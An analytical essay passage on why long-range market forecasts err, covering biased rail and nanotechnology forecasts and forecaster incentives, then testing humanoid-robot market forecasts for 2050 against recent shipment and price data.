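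They believe that misstatement explains much of the rail error. Honest forecasts should miss in both directions, as they did for roads, and should improve as forecasters learn from their mistakes, but rail forecasts did not improve in 30 years. They collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects, partly from the projects' managers. For rail, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation, while for roads the main explanations were technical.

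This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Kahneman's colleagues had no reason to deceive themselves, yet all their estimates were too low, so honest errors can also be one-sided. Many cities build a railway only once, which gives local planners little chance to learn. Some of the explanations came from managers and others from outside researchers, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not always tell which were which. They also chose projects they could find good data on, and those projects may not be typical.

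Another objection is that first-year traffic may understate a railway's eventual use, because passengers may take several years to change their habits. *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2013) discusses this "ramp-up" problem and the choice of sample. The forecasts in the study were also for the first year, so they should already have included a slow start, although a planner who forgot to include it would have made an honest mistake.

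Selection could also produce forecasts that are too high without any optimism or dishonesty. Suppose ten cities each plan a railway that would carry 100,000 passengers a day. Forecasters predict 60,000 in five cities and 140,000 in the other five, so their errors cancel out. If the government pays only for lines with forecasts above 100,000, it builds five railways, and all five carry 29 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that rail projects compete harder for money than road projects do. That would increase both the temptation to exaggerate and the effect of selection. Honest errors would have to be very large for selection alone to explain an average shortfall of half, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

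Market forecasts go through a similar selection. If five research firms publish figures for the same market, a start-up looking for investors can put the largest one in its business plan. The quoted forecasts would then be too high on average even if the five firms had no bias as a group.

Forecasters with no motive to exaggerate can also badly underestimate demand. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and planners adjusted their models as if the decline were permanent. Traffic then grew again, far beyond the forecasts, and the average error rose from 3 to 55 percent within about a decade.

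### When it pays to stand out

Incentives can distort a forecast even when every forecaster knows the true odds. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Their regular customers follow each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time.

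The occasional users create the distortion. Suppose ten research firms agree that a market has a 50 percent chance of reaching $10 billion, a 30 percent chance of reaching $30 billion and a 20 percent chance of reaching $100 billion. Occasional users will bring $1 million of business, which the firms that published the right figure will share equally. If all ten publish $10 billion, the most likely figure, each can expect 50 percent of $100,000, or $50,000. If one firm publishes $100 billion instead, it is much less likely to be right but would not have to share the business, so it can expect 20 percent of $1 million, or $200,000.

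Other firms therefore also have a reason to leave the crowd, and they keep switching until none can gain by it. In this example, they stop when they are divided as follows.

| Published forecast | Chance of being right | Firms that publish it | Expected business per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | 5 | $100,000 |
| $30 billion | 30% | 3 | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | 20% | 2 | $100,000 |

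The share of firms publishing each forecast now matches the probability that all ten privately assign to it, as Laster and colleagues show in general. Half the firms publish a figure that they consider less likely than $10 billion. As a group, the firms are not too optimistic, because their average forecast of $34 billion equals the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. However, a reader who sees only the most striking forecast gets a figure that even the firms publishing it give a one-in-five chance of being right.

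In the model, firms are more cautious when regular users matter more. Suppose these users take away $5,000 of business for every billion dollars by which a forecast misses. A forecast of $100 billion would miss by $66 billion on average and cost the firm $330,000. Either of the lower forecasts would miss by $24 billion on average and cost $120,000. The $210,000 difference is more than the $200,000 a firm could hope to gain by being the only one to publish $100 billion, so no firm would publish it.

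The 1997 version of *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts* tests the model on twenty years of forecasts of American national output. The average of all forecasts was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly published figures far from that average. Laster and colleagues also found that the distance varied with the forecaster's industry as their model predicts, with those who gain most from publicity straying furthest.

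A rival explanation for extreme forecasts is psychological. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to news. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports similar patterns among people who do not call themselves professional forecasters and presumably have no clients to attract. An analyst who over-reacts to two good years of robot sales will publish a forecast that is too high even with no incentive to do so.

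The model also assumes that forecasters are soon rewarded for being right. But a 25-year forecast brings publicity on the day it appears, long before anyone can check it, so the chance of being right and the penalty for a miss hardly affect the reward. If a large figure attracts more attention than a small one, forecasters no longer have a reason to spread out in both directions, and they can be too optimistic as a group. Laster and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the same reasoning.

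### A market too small for all its companies

Investors can make a related mistake when many companies enter the same promising market. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that large markets attract overconfident founders and investors, who each expect their own company to be among the winners. Investors then price each company as if it will succeed, and the prices add up to more than the market can support.

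In *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) calculated how much revenue each company selling online advertising in August 2015 would need in 2025 for investors to break even at its August 2015 share price. He held each company's eventual profit margin and cost of capital fixed. The required revenues added up to $523 billion, but Damodaran estimated that the whole online advertising market would be worth $466 billion in 2025, even if total advertising grew strongly and half of it moved online. His list left out private companies such as Snapchat, whose investors were counting on a share of the same market.

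The comparison is only as reliable as the $466 billion estimate, which was itself a long-range market forecast. Facebook, the largest company on the list, needed $129 billion of revenue in 2025 to justify its share price, and its parent company, Meta, had already reported $164.5 billion for 2024. Damodaran claimed only that the companies were too expensive as a group, but a larger market than he expected would weaken that claim too.

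His other examples ended worse for investors. In October 2018 the ten most valuable cannabis companies were together worth $48 billion, more than 20 times their revenue. Cautious forecasters expected worldwide cannabis sales to triple to $70 billion by 2024, and bolder ones expected almost $150 billion. Within about a year, cannabis shares had lost more than half their value. More than two thirds of the dozens of online retailers on the stock market in March 2000 failed, and Amazon lost 90 percent of its value before it recovered.

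Online shopping became an enormous market, so the people who forecast its growth in 1999 were right, but many people who invested in it were ruined. A forecast of a large market can be accurate and still mislead someone who uses it to value a single company.

The desire for a high share price also affects forecasts. Damodaran observes that young companies increasingly support their valuations with a figure for the total market they could serve, and define that market broadly to make the figure larger. When Uber went public in 2019, it estimated this market at more than $6 trillion, more than four times Bill Gurley's highest estimate in his dispute with Damodaran five years earlier.

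### Who pays for market research

Most published market forecasts come from firms that sell research. *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, by Pollock and Williams, describes several hundred such firms with combined sales of $6 billion, led by Gartner, whose forecasts for 3D printers were much too high. Pollock and Williams followed Gartner's work over several years, in a customer's office and at industry conferences, and report what they saw in *The business of expectations* (2010).

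Part of the money comes from organisations about to buy technology. An English local council, which Pollock and Williams call Melchester, was choosing software to manage its dealings with residents. It preferred a young supplier that nobody on its staff had heard of before, so it asked Gartner for an opinion. Gartner's analysts had not heard of the company either and advised against it. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for its kind of product. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to give too much weight to the company being little known. By then some of the council's staff had turned against the supplier, and the council dropped it.

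Gartner's definition of the market had thus helped decide who could sell in it. When a research firm has this much influence over buyers, suppliers that do not fit its classification have trouble finding customers, which can make the classification more accurate. The firm also uses the same definition to decide which sales to count when it measures the market.

Technology buyers pay for warnings as well as encouragement, and Pollock and Williams stress that analysts often criticise suppliers' claims. But the companies that sell a technology also buy forecasts, and they want something different. In Display Daily's *The Art of Technology Forecasts*, display-industry analyst Norbert Hildebrand explains that research firms produce forecasts to sell to companies in the market, and asks how anyone could sell a forecast that a product will never succeed. He writes that forecasters therefore often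 choose the most optimistic outlook, which helps start-ups attract investors.

Hildebrand offers a second reason why so many forecasts show slow growth followed by a steep rise. Forecasters apply the adoption curve of an earlier success to the new product before any factory makes it or anyone knows how consumers will react. This can make forecasts too high even when forecasters are honest, because failed products have no such curve to copy. He also admits that early forecasts for tablet computers and electronic book readers were too low, so commercial interest does not guarantee a high figure.

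Research firms seldom suffer for a long-range forecast that fails. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. About ten years after making the prediction, he asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had courses that were partly online. He had also predicted that a new online university would have a dramatic effect on higher education. It had offered few courses, but he now said it had succeeded by making other universities think about technology.

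The audience laughed along, and nobody seriously challenged him. One conference session cannot show how clients generally react, and this analyst was at least willing to bring up his mistakes. But Pollock and Williams suggest that people generally feel unable to hold anyone responsible for a distant prediction because it involves so many uncertainties, whereas they can check a short-term assessment of a supplier and complain if it is wrong.

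### The trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

One famous forecast of the market for nanotechnology grew as different organisations used it. Nanotechnology means engineering matter at scales below 100 nanometres, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, to obtain properties that larger pieces of the same material lack. In 2000 a workshop of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, estimated that products in which nanotechnology played a key role would be worth more than $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015.

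The NSF estimate covered whole products, such as drugs and electronics, and not just the nanotechnology inside them. This distinction soon disappeared. O'Reilly's *Boom, Bust, and Nanotechnology* said that, according to the NSF, "the industry" could grow from essentially nothing to $1 trillion in fifteen years, and would be bigger than the American software or car industry. The workshop had also expected the field to need about 2 million workers, but the consulting firm Cientifica later gave the NSF's figure as over 200 million.

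In 2004 Lux Research, the firm that later forecast the 3D printing market, predicted that products incorporating new kinds of nanotechnology would bring in $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15 percent of the world's manufacturing output. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that for the forecast Lux modelled 42 product segments and interviewed more than 100 executives, researchers and academics. But *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the American nanotechnology programme, says the committee "could not verify the basis for these estimates".

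Most of the $2.6 trillion came from counting the full price of every product that contained any nanotechnology. According to Assembly's *Nanotechnology Poised to Affect Manufacturing Worldwide*, Lux expected sales of the basic nanomaterials to reach only about $13 billion. A third method counts only the extra amount that customers pay for the improved product. UPI's *Nano World* (2006) reports that products with nanotechnology cost 11 percent more on average at the time than comparable products without it. If that premium still applied in 2014, the three methods would give these results.

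| What the forecaster counts | Market in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Sales of nanomaterials | $13 billion |
| Extra price of products that contain them | about $260 billion |
| Full price of products that contain them | $2,600 billion |

The largest figure is 200 times the smallest, and the factor can be higher for a single product. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes an example from Cientifica, which used the same method. A $100 dose of a drug may contain 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, but the whole $100 goes into the total. Michael Berger, who wrote the article, compares this to the market for colour pigments. Pigment makers sold $2 billion to $3 billion of pigment a year in the United States, and nobody added the value of all the painted, printed and dyed goods to that figure.

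Counting full prices can be legitimate if the aim is to show how many industries a technology will affect. Lux described its figure as sales of products incorporating nanotechnology, and said that nanotechnology was not an industry. But the figure is a poor basis for estimating how much a nanotechnology company could earn. Berger describes a promoter who tells investors that a company needs only 0.1 percent of a trillion-dollar market to earn $1 billion. For a company that makes nanomaterials, $1 billion would be almost 8 percent of the nanomaterial sales that Lux expected in 2014.

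Even within this method, the total depended on judgements about what to include. Cientifica's forecast for 2015 was $1.5 trillion without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them. The American Ceramic Society reported that Lux had raised its forecast for 2015 to $3.1 trillion. Lux then cut it by 21 percent to $2.5 trillion in *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009), citing the recession. Lux's figures for past sales also varied. It told the US Senate in 2008 that products worth $88 billion had incorporated new nanotechnology in 2007, but the regional figures for that year that the American Ceramic Society quotes from Lux add up to $146 billion.

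The testimony to the Senate shows how the forecast entered policy. Congress was deciding whether to renew the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that began in 2001. Nordan's *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery* (2008) cited the $2.6 trillion forecast on its first page and argued that Congress should renew the programme and shift some of its money towards manufacturing. Nordan was the president of Lux, which advised businesses on nanotechnology. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) called the trillion-dollar market "the standard justification" for funding requests in the field.

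According to The Conversation's *The BS and the science of nanotechnology*, most experts saw the nanotechnology label as more marketing than science but accepted it because it promised funding. Chemists and materials scientists began to call their existing work nanotechnology. This relabelling also makes growth harder to measure, because a count of nanotechnology products can rise when companies rename existing products.

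In February 2014 the NSF announced that the forecast had come true two years early. According to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products had risen from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. Lux produced the count, and the NSF and the federal nanotechnology office helped pay for it. The announcement called the study independent, but the NSF had made the forecast being checked, and Lux sold similar forecasts. The count may still be right, but nobody without a stake in the answer had measured the outcome.

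Lux's count also suggests that its own forecast was much too high. If revenue had kept growing at its 2010 to 2012 rate of about 47 percent a year, it would have reached roughly $1.6 trillion in 2014. Lux had forecast $2.6 trillion, about 1.6 times as much.

The NSF's trillion-dollar forecast looks much less accurate when the market is defined more narrowly. A market report discussed in IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* estimated worldwide nanotechnology sales at $26 billion for 2015. The forecast was about 38 times that figure. The article defends using more than one measure, on the grounds that sales of materials miss much of a technology's economic effect.

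The American figures are just as hard to reconcile. Lux put US revenue from nano-enabled products at $318 billion in 2013. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) describes a later study for the federal programme that added up the revenue of companies clearly in the nanotechnology business and arrived at $67 billion to $83 billion for 2022. Adding semiconductors raised this to $268 billion to $297 billion, still less than Lux's 2013 figure. The difference comes mainly from what each study included.

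The forecast ratio is therefore at most 1 or about 38, depending on what counts as nanotechnology. The workshop's estimate does not settle the question, because "a key role" can mean almost anything. Harper writes in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, "A scale of measurement is not a market segment." The figures have nevertheless kept growing. A slide by Roco (2020), the NSF's senior adviser for nanotechnology, gives $30 trillion for new products by 2030.

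### Whether an inflated forecast can be useful

Some scholars think accuracy is the wrong test for such forecasts. Pollock and Williams review research on how expectations help to create technologies. A large promise attracts researchers, investors and officials, whose money and work make it more likely to come true. On this view, promoters set their first promises high because modest ones would not attract anyone, and a forecast can be useful even if the market never reaches the predicted size.

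Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that came true because people acted on it. Chip makers believed the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, so they paid for the research that made it happen. A company that doubted the prediction risked falling behind its competitors.

Nordan made a similar argument for nanotechnology, telling the Senate that the federal programme had helped persuade venture capitalists to invest. They put $632 million into American nanotechnology start-ups in 2007, more than four times as much as in the year before the programme began. Large American companies spent $2.4 billion on nanotechnology research that year, 6.6 times as much as in 2000. His main example was A123Systems, a battery maker that had grown from a few dozen employees to more than 1,000 in four years.

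The timing fits his argument, but it does not show how much of the money came because of the programme, let alone the forecast. Companies were also relabelling existing research as nanotechnology, which would raise the totals without any new spending. A123Systems filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

High expectations have often failed to create a market. American robot makers expanded because they believed the forecasts of the early 1980s, but the expected orders did not come. Companies that believed in Moore's law could fulfil it themselves by designing better chips, whereas robot makers could not make other manufacturers buy robots. A shared forecast is therefore more likely to help when the main obstacle is a lack of research or investment. It can do little if the product is too expensive for its customers or does not do what they need.

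Publishing a high revenue forecast can make it less accurate. Pollock and Williams mention the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's term for this, counter-performativity, which he uses for economic theories that change the economy so that it fits them less well. If a forecast of a huge market persuades fifty companies to enter it, they may build too much capacity and have to cut their prices. Customers benefit and the technology may spread faster, but the companies earn less revenue than forecast.

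Inflated forecasts also draw money away from other uses. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that cities probably failed to build some worthwhile projects because others had more exaggerated forecasts. Disappointment can also damage a whole field's reputation, as it did for the American robot industry. For some technologies, a few successes may repay all the money lost on failures, as supporters of high expectations can argue. But the investors who lose money are usually not the people who benefit, and they had reason to think the forecast was someone's best estimate.

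## The humanoid robot forecasts for 2050

Nobody can tell yet how accurate the humanoid robot forecasts for 2050 are, but readers can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other, compare the growth they require with growth in earlier markets, and see how accurate the same forecasters have been over a year or two.

### Morgan Stanley's billion robots

Morgan Stanley forecast in April 2025 that slightly more than 1 billion humanoid robots would be in use in 2050. About 930 million would do simple, repetitive work, mostly for industry and commerce, and 80 million would be in homes. China would have 302.3 million and the United States 77.7 million. Adoption would stay slow until the mid-2030s, with only 13 million robots in use in 2035, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025).

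The bank estimated that a humanoid cost about $200,000 in rich countries in 2024. It expects the price to fall to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050, or to as little as $15,000 in poorer countries that use Chinese suppliers. About 10 percent of American households would own one by then, ranging from 3 percent of those earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year to 33 percent of those earning more than $200,000.

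The sources are less clear about what the $5 trillion covers. Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050* explains that the model's $4.7 trillion a year is hardware revenue, and that software, data and services bring the total to $5 trillion. Morgan Stanley's own summary includes repair, maintenance and supply chains in the $5 trillion in one sentence but adds them to it in another. Adam Jonas, who leads the bank's research on cars, calls the figure a total addressable market in Morgan Stanley's podcast *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025), which would make it an upper limit on the market's size. But he also explains it as the value of the units sold into a population of 1 billion robots, which is an estimate of the market's size.

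If the forecast is of market size, dividing the revenue by the price gives the number of robots sold in 2050. The last column of this table shows how long each robot would last if the number in use had stopped growing by then.

| Average price | Robots sold in 2050 | Share of robots in use | Implied lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 313 million | 31% | 3.2 years |
| $25,000 | 188 million | 19% | 5.4 years |
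| $50,000 | 94 million | 9% | 10.7 years |

Another of the bank's figures helps to choose between these rows. Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list* reports the bank's forecast that the Chinese market will exceed 6 trillion yuan, or about $820 billion, by 2050. At $15,000 each, that would buy 55 million robots, 18 percent of the number in use in China. If the rest of the world also bought 18 percent of its stock each year, it would buy about 128 million robots. Their average price would have to be about $30,000 for the worldwide total to reach $4.7 trillion. That is between the bank's two prices, so the model is consistent if buyers purchase roughly 180 million robots a year and each lasts at least five or six years.

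The assumed price declines look cautious compared with those of other technologies. The number of robots would double 16.6 times in growing from 10,000 to 1 billion. If the price fell from $200,000 to $50,000 over that growth, it would drop 8 percent with each doubling, and if it fell to $15,000, it would drop 14 percent, compared with 20 to 25 percent for solar panels. But assuming a smaller price decline raises the revenue forecast. If humanoids became 20 percent cheaper with each doubling, they would cost about $5,000 in 2050, and 180 million of them would bring in $0.9 trillion. To reach $4.7 trillion at that price, manufacturers would have to sell almost a billion robots a year.

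### Forty trillion dollars of labour

Jonas prefers another way of estimating the opportunity. About 4 billion people work, and he puts their pay at $10,000 each:

4 billion workers × $10,000 = $40 trillion a year

This is about a third of world output. Jonas considers it a more accurate guide to the robots' economic potential than the number of units times their price.

The result is the cost of all human work, so it is closest to an economic impact estimate in which machines take over every job, not a forecast of robot makers' revenue. Robots would have to cost less than the workers they replace, or employers would save nothing by buying them. The consulting firm Roland Berger projects that a humanoid will cost about $2 an hour to run. If robots replaced all 4 billion workers at that rate for 2,000 hours a year each, employers would pay $16 trillion a year, and only part of this would go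 to robot makers. The calculation also includes no date and no estimate of how many employers would buy robots. Jonas warns in the same podcast that there is "a lot of false precision" in scenarios of this kind.

### Larger figures a year later

In May 2026 Morgan Stanley put the humanoid market in 2050 at $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The bank still expected 1 billion robots in use, 302.3 million of them in China. Its forecast of yearly revenue per robot therefore rose from about $4,700 to $7,500. This requires higher prices, faster replacement or a wider definition of the market that includes more services. Higher prices are the least likely explanation, since the same analysts noted that the average price of robots from Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, had dropped to about $25,000.

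Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Almanac* (2025) reports that the bank's $25 trillion forecast, from December 2025, is for sales of all robot hardware in 2050, not just humanoids. Sales would rise from about $100 billion in 2025, and the number of robots sold each year would rise from 24 million to 1.4 billion. These figures imply an average price of $17,900 per robot in 2050, more than four times the 2025 average. The likely reason is a change in the mix of robots sold, since the total includes self-driving taxis. Maliarenko, in *$25 trillion in revenue*, reports that humanoids and robotaxis account for more than half of the total. If humanoids bring in $7.5 trillion, robotaxis must bring in at least $5 trillion, about twice what the car industry now earns from selling vehicles.

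Other revisions have also been upward. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the United States in 2050 from 63 million humanoids to 77.7 million. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its forecast of the world market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion within a year. It also raised its forecast of shipments fourfold, to 1.4 million. Forecast revenue rose more than forecast shipments, so the implied average price went up by almost 60 percent, although Goldman had just cut its estimate of the cost of materials by 40 percent. Goldman's report includes a notice that the firm "may have a conflict of interest".

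Repeated upward revisions can mean that forecasters are catching up with a fast-growing market, as they did with solar power. But forecasts of American nuclear capacity also rose for nine years before they fell, and the earliest forecast was the most accurate.

The press can add its own errors. The Christian Post reported that about 930 million humanoids would be doing repetitive work within a decade. That number is Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050, and it is about 70 times the bank's forecast for 2035.

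### What other forecasters expect

Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts almost 650 million humanoids and a $7 trillion market by 2050. RBC Capital Markets estimates a total addressable market of $9 trillion, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) gives baseline and optimistic scenarios for the revenue of the companies that make the finished robots. Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026).

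| Forecaster | Made | Target year | Robots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million sold that year | $38 billion |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 2035 | 10–30 million sold that year | $300–750 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 2035 | 13 million in use | not given |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 2050 | 100–200 million sold that year | $2–4 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $4.7–5 trillion |
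| Citi | 2024 | 2050 | 650 million in use | $7 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $7.5 trillion |
| RBC | 2026 | 2050 | not given | $9 trillion |
| Bank of America | 2026 | 2060 | 3 billion | not given |

The revenue forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of 4.5, and those for 2035 by a factor of 20. Forecasts usually diverge more at longer horizons. One possible reason these do the opposite is that forecasters base their 2050 figures on the same large totals, such as the world's workforce or the car industry, while their 2035 figures depend on how soon the robots can do useful work. The closer agreement about 2050 is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

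Goldman Sachs appears to have kept its low figure. Its *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) forecasts that Korean companies will make 412,000 robots in 2035, or 30 percent of production, which implies 1.4 million worldwide. Roland Berger's baseline forecast is seven times as high.

The forecasters also disagree about who the customers will be. Morgan Stanley puts 8 percent of the robots in homes, while RBC expects households to provide a third of the revenue, according to AllMind's *The $9 trillion opportunity in humanoid robotics*. Morgan Stanley puts 30 percent of the robots in China, and RBC expects China to make up about 61 percent of the market. RBC assumes an average price of about $25,000, so its $9 trillion would buy 360 million robots. That is about twice the sales in Morgan Stanley's 2025 model if the $9 trillion is a yearly figure, but RBC's forecast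 is much smaller if the $9 trillion is the cost of equipping every possible buyer once.

### What manufacturers have sold so far

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installed. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000. The highest count comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese manufacturers.

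Counterpoint, whose count is the middle one, found that more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

This is enough to test some short-range forecasts. *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000* (Popa, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting Chinese shipments of 14,000, then raised its forecast to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June. According to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), Chinese manufacturers make more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids, so the first forecast was probably too low by a factor of more than three. The comparison is rough because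 the bank leaves out robots that manufacturers keep for their own use.

Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, about 1.7 times the likely total. Early in the year, iTiger's *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* reported Goldman's forecast of 51,000, which looks almost exactly right.

Barchart reports that in 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, aimed to produce about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and 50,000 the next. Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported by Fortune (2026). The company has since delayed public sales to the end of 2027, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026).

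Prices are much lower than Morgan Stanley assumed for rich countries. World revenue in 2025 was just over $500 million, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026), or roughly $31,000 per robot. However, many of these robots are small models for shows and laboratories, so their prices are a poor guide to what a robot that can lift boxes all day will cost.

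Falling prices may already be holding back revenue. Unitree's revenue grew by 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Worldwide humanoid shipments grew faster, almost quadrupling in the first half of the year, though the two rates are not fully comparable because Unitree also sells four-legged robots. Unitree's profit rose much faster than its revenue, which suggests its costs are falling too.

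The robots' uses differ most from the forecasts. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 percent served or guided visitors, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received roughly 4,000 robots. Counterpoint had forecast that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of the robots installed that year. Installations will probably pass 100,000 earlier than forecast, but the industrial share would have to quadruple within about a year to reach 72 percent.

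Robots that produce training data made up 22 percent of humanoid revenue in 2025. Their buyers want recordings of robots at work, which developers use to train better robots. These are real sales, but they depend on the belief that a larger market will follow. If developers lose confidence or collect enough data, the orders could stop, as General Motors' orders did in the 1980s. Morgan Stanley makes a similar point in Webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026): "Development spending can drive hardware orders before widespread commercial adoption".

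### The growth the forecasts require

Going from 13 million humanoids in 2035 to 1 billion in 2050 requires growth of about 34 percent a year for fifteen years. If their number instead grew 25 percent a year, as the number of American computers did in the 1960s and 1970s, there would be about 370 million in 2050. At 18 percent a year, the growth rate for American factory robots around 1980, there would be about 160 million.

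Mobile phones did better, with the number of American subscribers growing by 43 percent a year from late 1987 to the end of 2000. Growth of 34 percent a year is therefore possible for something that almost everyone wants, but a phone cost only about $40 a month by 2000.

In Morgan Stanley's model, growth could not stay at 34 percent until 2050. At that rate, the number of robots in use would rise by 250 million in the last year, more than the roughly 180 million total sales that the revenue and prices imply. If growth slows before 2050, it has to be well above 34 percent in the late 2030s.

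Even reaching 13 million robots in 2035 would require growth of 79 percent a year for nine years. This assumes a starting point of about 70,000 humanoids in use, which is the sum of 2025 installations and the likely total for 2026, ignoring older and scrapped machines. Fast growth is easier from such a small base, and the current rate is higher than 79 percent, but Gartner also assumed in its 3D printer forecasts that a few years of very fast growth would continue.

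Forecasts for 2030 are the earliest that can show whether growth lasts. The table gives the growth each forecast requires from about 54,000 robots in 2026, except that Morgan Stanley's forecast for China starts from the bank's own figure of 50,000. The forecast in the second row is from the research firm IDC (2026).

| Forecast | Robots sold in 2030 | Growth required per year |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 | 73% |
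| IDC | 510,000 | 75% |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 1 million | 107% |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million | 117% |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 3 million | 173% |

### Whether humanoids are different

Advances in AI are a good argument for expecting humanoids to succeed where earlier robots disappointed. Unlike most factory robots of the early 1980s, modern robots have cameras and learn from examples, and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In one robotics test that Morgan Stanley cites, the success rate of a newer AI model rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent.

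In the same result, the robot still failed more than half the time, so much work remains. Reliability matters more in a long task because every step has to work. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the robot completes the task only about 60 percent of the time. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, that rises to about 90 percent. Even then, a factory would have to send a worker to correct one attempt in ten, and it may save little.

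Goldman thinks the main bottleneck is a shortage of data from the physical world. Chatbot developers could train their models on existing text, but nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of robots handling objects. Optimists reply that every robot sold will help to supply this data, so sales and abilities will reinforce each other. That is plausible, but it depends on what the robots do, because thousands of robots that dance or greet visitors will not produce much data about assembling a gearbox.

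Costs are a stronger argument. Bank of America estimates that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Unitree sells its robots for an average of $25,000 at a gross margin of about 60 percent, so each one already costs about $10,000 to make. Sheng Zhong, who leads Morgan Stanley's research on Chinese industry, points out that the Chinese government is supporting humanoids as it supported solar panels and electric cars before those industries grew rapidly. Humanoids could also avoid some of the installation costs that made up more than half the price of a robot system in the 1980s, because they can use tools and workplaces designed for people.

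Labour shortages may also raise demand for humanoid robots. Roland Berger expects the working-age population to shrink by up to 22 percent in some regions by 2050. Similar shortages helped raise demand for factory robots in Japan, Sweden and West Germany.

Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker depends on how long it lasts and how fast it works. The purchase price of a $25,000 robot comes to $1.04 an hour if it runs 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years, but $4.17 an hour if it runs 2,000 hours a year for three years. Repairs, electricity and supervision are extra. At Jonas's figure of $10,000 a year, the average worker costs about $5 an hour. Even if Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour proves right, a robot that works at half a person's speed would cost $4 to do what a person does in an hour. That would still be cheap in the United States, but only 8 percent of the robots in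 Morgan Stanley's model are there.

Current machines are far from running 16 hours a day for five years. Roland Berger reports that they run for two to eight hours on a charge and that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. It estimates that the cost of critical parts such as actuators, the motors that move the joints, must fall by 50 to 90 percent. Safety standards for robots are written for machines that stay in a fixed area or follow predictable movements, and new standards will take at least two to three years. The firm expects robots to need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended surroundings. Its article *Humanoid robots* (2026) acknowledges that there are "only very few productive use cases" today, although its more conservative scenario still reaches $2 trillion.

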